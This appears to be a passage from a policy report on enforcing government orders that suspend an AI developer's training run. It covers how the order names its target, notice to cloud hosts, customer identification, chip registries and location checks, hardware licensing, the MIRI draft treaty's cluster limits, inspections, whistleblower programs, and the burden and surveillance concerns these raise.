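A suspension order can name a facility, a customer account, a developer or a training run. An inspector can easily check whether a named facility has stopped, but the developer can move the work elsewhere. Naming an account spares the provider's other customers, but the developer or a company it controls can open another account. An order naming the developer covers every site, as long as a court can punish the developer. Naming the run and its weights fits the purpose best, but a cloud provider can't carry out such an order on its own, because its records list the chips and hours used, not which model a customer is training.

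A drafter can combine these by addressing the order to the developer, using the weights to define what has to stop, and attaching a list of the accounts and buildings this covers at each host.

An order that covers only "the run" could let the developer start a new run from the last checkpoint, so it is safer to cover any further training that starts from the model's weights. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, similarly covered copies and modified versions under the developer's control. An order worded this way would still miss distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the old one's answers. Ansari lists distillation among the known loopholes in compute thresholds, and an order could also cover it by name.

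The order should also require the developer to keep its checkpoints and report where they are, rather than delete them. Barnett argues that a state may be unable to prove to others that it has deleted every copy of a model, since the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. A regulator would have the same trouble with a company. It could confirm that the reported copies are still in place, but not that there are no others.

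Barnett's last resort for verifying the halt itself is to power off or disconnect the chips and let inspectors look. That would suit a cluster that only one developer uses, but in a shared data center it would also stop everyone else's work.

### Reaching every host at once

Suppose the government notifies cloud A on Monday and clouds B and C on Wednesday. A 12-terabyte checkpoint takes under three hours to send at 10 Gbps, so the developer could send about 18 copies elsewhere in those 48 hours. Notifying all three in the same hour removes that opportunity. Rahman similarly recommends that inspectors coordinate their visits across a suspected network, because some training software tolerates the loss of a site.

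The notice could tell hosts to preserve stored data, refuse new training jobs, and close the developer's account only if the developer has not stopped by a stated time. A cooperative developer could then stop cleanly and leave its other products running, while an abrupt closure might take those down too.

Cloud D is a harder case because it has never dealt with the developer and so receives no notice. The order can forbid the developer to move the work. Publishing the order makes it harder for D to claim ignorance. Regulators could also require providers to check large new customers against a list of suspended developers, as banks check sanctions lists.

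A recent American rule has a similar trigger for a different purpose. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule covers advanced chips already installed in a data center. The center needs a license to start using them to provide large amounts of computing power to a company based in China or another listed country, even if the owner took no part in the original export. A law on suspension orders could likewise apply when a host takes on a suspended developer.

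The order should also require the developer to submit a signed list of every site, host, account and stored checkpoint within a day or so, and to report any changes. The developer already has most of this information, because it had to configure its software to connect the sites. If it lies, prosecutors may find it easier to prove that it left a site off the list than to prove what the chips there were computing.

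Some of these elements come from published texts, and others are inferences from how the training methods work:

| Element of the order | Basis |
|---|---|
| Reasons, an expiry date and conditions for resuming | Published proposal in *The Law of Stop*, written for AI agents |
| Copies and modified versions under the developer's control | Published text of SB 1047 |
| New models trained on the old one's answers | Inference from known loopholes in compute thresholds |
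| Notice to all hosts in the same hour | Inference; Rahman proposes coordination for inspections |
| A bar on new hosts | Inference; the American chip rule has a comparable trigger |
| The developer's list of sites | Inference; MIRI's draft agreement requires owners to register clusters |

### How ready the search tools are

If the developer's list is false or missing, authorities need other ways to find the sites. Rahman rated several methods by how well they would work against private groups and against governments, and by the burden on everyone else. Ansari rated how close many of them are to being usable, where "near-term" means that a measure needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

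| Measure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on others | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Near-term |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Near-term |
| Time-limited chip licenses | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Needs research |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Not rated |
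| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Usable now |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Not rated |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | Not rated |

Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious transfers, but concedes that skilled adversaries might avoid detection. Rahman is more pessimistic about detection. In the simulation, a run of more than 10^25 FLOP needs less than 40 Mbps of traffic per node, below the average American upload speed of 57 Mbps. The developer could disguise this traffic with irregular timing and private networks.

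### Identifying customers and pooling records

Under a customer identification rule, a cloud provider checks who owns and runs the company renting its chips, and how the company says it will use them. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers would also add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reached a set fraction of a regulatory threshold. Providers would do this without looking at the customer's code or data.

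Each provider sees only its own share of a run. At 30% of peak speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 94 million H100-hours. If a warning came when a customer had used a quarter of those hours at one provider, a customer that divided the run equally among five providers would use 20% at each and trigger no warning. If the providers pooled their totals, the warning would come a quarter of the way through the run.

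Pooling records across providers only works if the providers can tell when several customers belong to one developer, so they need ownership records as well as chip counts. Ownership records also matter after an order is issued, because a host has to know which accounts belong to the developer's subsidiaries.

Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to counter compute structuring. Regulators might detect parallel sites from the volume of data they exchange and the internet addresses they contact, but the developer could delay some exchanges by a few training steps to make the pattern harder to recognize.

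Software that recognizes training from power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy in cooperative conditions, according to Ansari. Even at that accuracy, it could raise many false alarms. If 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs were AI training and the software misclassified 5% of each kind, it would find 95 of the training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others. Ansari adds that accuracy falls when a run is split between providers, and that nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who try to fool it.

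None of this covers chips that a developer owns and runs itself.

### Does the November 2026 chip rule help?

The American rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, focuses more on customers than on chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Suppliers need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) estimates that this threshold equals about 750 H100s.

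BIS expects suppliers to keep records of a data center's customer checks, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data center will not share the information, the government presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The rule also covers customers that train models for a company in one of the listed countries, which makes it harder to evade the rule through an intermediary.

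The provision on "linked data centers" is the most useful one against training spread across several sites. It adds together sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including over digital links. Three sites with 500 H100s each would be below the threshold separately but above it together, whereas the American reporting rule of 2023 counted only chips in a single building. But it is unclear whether a DiLoCo run would make data centers owned by three unrelated companies count as linked. They would hold copies of the same model but might otherwise share only a customer.

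The rule would help enforce a suspension order only indirectly, by making foreign data centers keep better customer records. It doesn't cover a run by an American developer with no customers in the listed countries. Its legal basis is also open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule departs from BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing and that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act.

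### Registering and locating chips

A chip registry would give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners from manufacture to disposal. Rahman argues that it would especially help against distributed training, because a distributed run needs more chips than a centralized one. New chips would be easier to track than those already sold, since fewer than two dozen plants made the most advanced kinds in 2023. Among the chips that are harder to trace, Barnett points to smuggled chips with no formal records and those in military data centers that governments may refuse to open.

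A small gap in a chip registry could leave enough chips for a large run. If the registry covered 99% of the more than 15 million H100-equivalents that existed at the start of 2026, at least 150,000 would be missing. Rahman's largest simulated run uses about 75,000, and the one designed to reach the EU threshold uses 544. Some countries are starting with less demanding rules than a registry. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

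Location checks would show whether a registered chip is where its owner claims. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Given the speed of light in fiber, a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is within about 500 kilometers of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer.

Brass and Aarne, whom Ansari cites, estimate that a software version of the location checks would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. A network that small could often show roughly which region a chip is in, which is what export officials want to know, but it couldn't distinguish a hidden cluster from a university laboratory across the street. The checks would be more useful for revealing chips that stop replying, since Rahman expects that a large group doing so would alert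 the authorities.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the chip-tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a claim by Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that Nvidia's representatives told him privately they could do the tracking. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

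Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense package, which had not passed as of early December. The bill would not necessarily require location checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a committee version from March that lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits. That version gives the department up to a year to require them and applies only to chips exported to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not cover an American developer's domestic sites.

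### Chips that need a license to run

Hardware licensing could disable chips without the host's help. Ansari describes a design from the research organization RAND in which each chip holds a license that a regulator renews periodically. If the license expires, the chip drops to 1% of normal performance. With 30-day licenses, refusing renewal would disable the chips within 30 days, when a run with 60 days left would be at most halfway through its remaining work.

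The regulator would have to know which chips the developer was using, and in a rented data center these can change from day to day. Refusing to renew a chip's license would also disable it for the next customer, unless the license were tied to a particular user.

Chips on the market today lack this function, and Rahman notes that it can't be added to most of them later. Ansari cites an estimate that such controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely. If work started now, they would be widespread by roughly 2032 to 2034. Other countries may also refuse to buy chips that Washington can disable. One proposal would require a majority of a group of governments to approve each license, but nobody has worked out the details.

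Rahman also discusses a rule built into the hardware that would allow fast communication only within a fixed set of chips, and says it would block the traffic that DiLoCo needs. That seems doubtful, because one version in Ansari's survey would still allow up to 1 gigabyte per second outside the set, which is 80 times the speed of the links between nodes in Rahman's simulation.

### The treaty draft and its memory limit

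MIRI's draft international agreement, which Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025, would address small clusters directly. It would monitor runs between 10^22 FLOP and its ban at 10^24, and owners would have to register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. MIRI quotes the definition, which counts chips as one cluster in any of these cases:

- They are in the same place.
- The links between their machines exceed 25 Gbps in total.
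- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

The last test covers a DiLoCo run over home internet connections, which a rule based only on link speed would miss. Proving that a node belongs to such a run would still be a problem, because an inspector who found one node of 16 H100s would see a cluster that needed no registration, and the owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

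The draft originally measured clusters only by computing speed, which favored older chips with a lot of memory. Fifty of Nvidia's A100s are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes (GB) of memory to the H100s' 1,280 GB. More memory lets a node hold a bigger model, which makes training across many nodes more efficient. MIRI therefore added a memory limit of 1,280 GB. An unregistered node could have at most 16 A100s, and the largest model it could hold would shrink from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion.

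Rahman calculates that the limit would force a developer to use about five times as many nodes to train a model of the same quality and would raise the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP by roughly 50%. In an earlier summary, MIRI wrote that the cost would nearly double. A developer that could already spend $31 million could afford either increase, so the limit helps mainly by creating more sites for inspectors and informants to find. It needs no new technology, but it requires a government that already requires registration.

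### Inspections and insiders

Inspectors can visit data centers today without any new technology, and a single node may hold evidence of where the others are. Rahman cites as a precedent the inspections that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear sites, up to 18 a year. Inspecting data centers would take far more staff if regulators had to search thousands of small sites. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that if audits are only "periodic", as in one option in the Chip Security Act, a host could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive.

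Whistleblower programs reward and protect insiders who report a violation. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty, and the Senate has passed a bill to create a similar program for chip export violations. Rahman would extend the idea to illegal training runs. Such a program would work with existing chips, and it would work better against scattered runs, since every technician who installs or repairs a node could report the run.

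A large team is much less likely than a small one to keep an illegal run secret. Suppose each person involved has an independent 2% chance of reporting the run before it finishes. A team of 10 would have an 82% chance of keeping the secret, while a team of 200 would have less than a 2% chance. The 2% is invented, and people who choose to join an illegal project may be less likely to report it. Informants would be of little use against a foreign government's project, where speaking up could be dangerous.

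### Would this mean controlling all computing?

These measures cover only a narrow class of specialized chips made in a few factories, and at Rahman's prices, 16 H100s cost $400,000 before servers and networking. Supporters can cite these facts in reply to Mueller, who thinks that governing AI compute would require total control of computing infrastructure.

Mueller's objection becomes stronger as the computation needed to train a given model falls. A node of 16 H100s, the largest that could stay unregistered, performs about 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP in 4.5 months. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would fit on one such node once that requirement had fallen about 1,800-fold. That would take about seven years at the slowest rate of progress Barnett cites, 3-fold a year, and less than two at the fastest, 60-fold. If progress slowed to 50% a year, as Rahman assumes it would under an agreement, it would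 take more than 18 years.

Barnett accepts that compute governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. The plan in *The Closing Window* therefore also restricts research that makes training more efficient or easier to distribute. Governments might track researchers and regularly interview them about their work. Mueller could fairly say that this extends control well beyond chips, though it would not control all computing. A temporary order against one company would not need these research restrictions.

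### The burden on ordinary users

Rahman expects the registration threshold to impose little burden because research workstations with four to eight chips, ordinary cloud rentals and eight-chip servers with 640 GB of memory all fall below it. Eight-chip H100 servers do fall below it, but newer ones don't. By Rahman's figures, each chip in Nvidia's GB200 system has 192 GB of memory and is 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so eight of them would exceed the limits on both memory and speed. Covenant-72B required each participant to have a server of about this kind, so under the agreement every participant would have had to register.

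More universities and small companies will exceed the monitoring threshold as they replace their equipment. Governments could raise the threshold to exempt them, but that would also allow larger secret nodes. Barnett suggests lowering the maximum size of unmonitored clusters if the memory limit proves inadequate, though this would make tracking more intrusive. Puri, whom Ansari cites, warns that lowering thresholds to catch small dangerous models would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

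### Surveillance

Records of computing use can reveal commercial plans, and an oppressive government could use a chip registry to decide whom to target. Ansari also points to possible conflicts with European privacy law. Providers can reveal less by sharing only customer identities and chip-hours, as Egan and Heim propose. Secure hardware might eventually let developers prove facts about a run without revealing its data or weights, but the versions Ansari reviewed did not yet work across many chips. Even if that changes, Ansari expects regulators to face a tradeoff between privacy and the strength of the proof.

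Enforcing an order requires much less information than searching for secret runs. Once a court has named a developer, a provider only has to report whether that company or its subsidiaries have an account, and stop the training there. Continuously pooling everyone's records is useful mainly for finding undeclared runs. A government could require providers to comply with orders in this way now and debate pooling separately.
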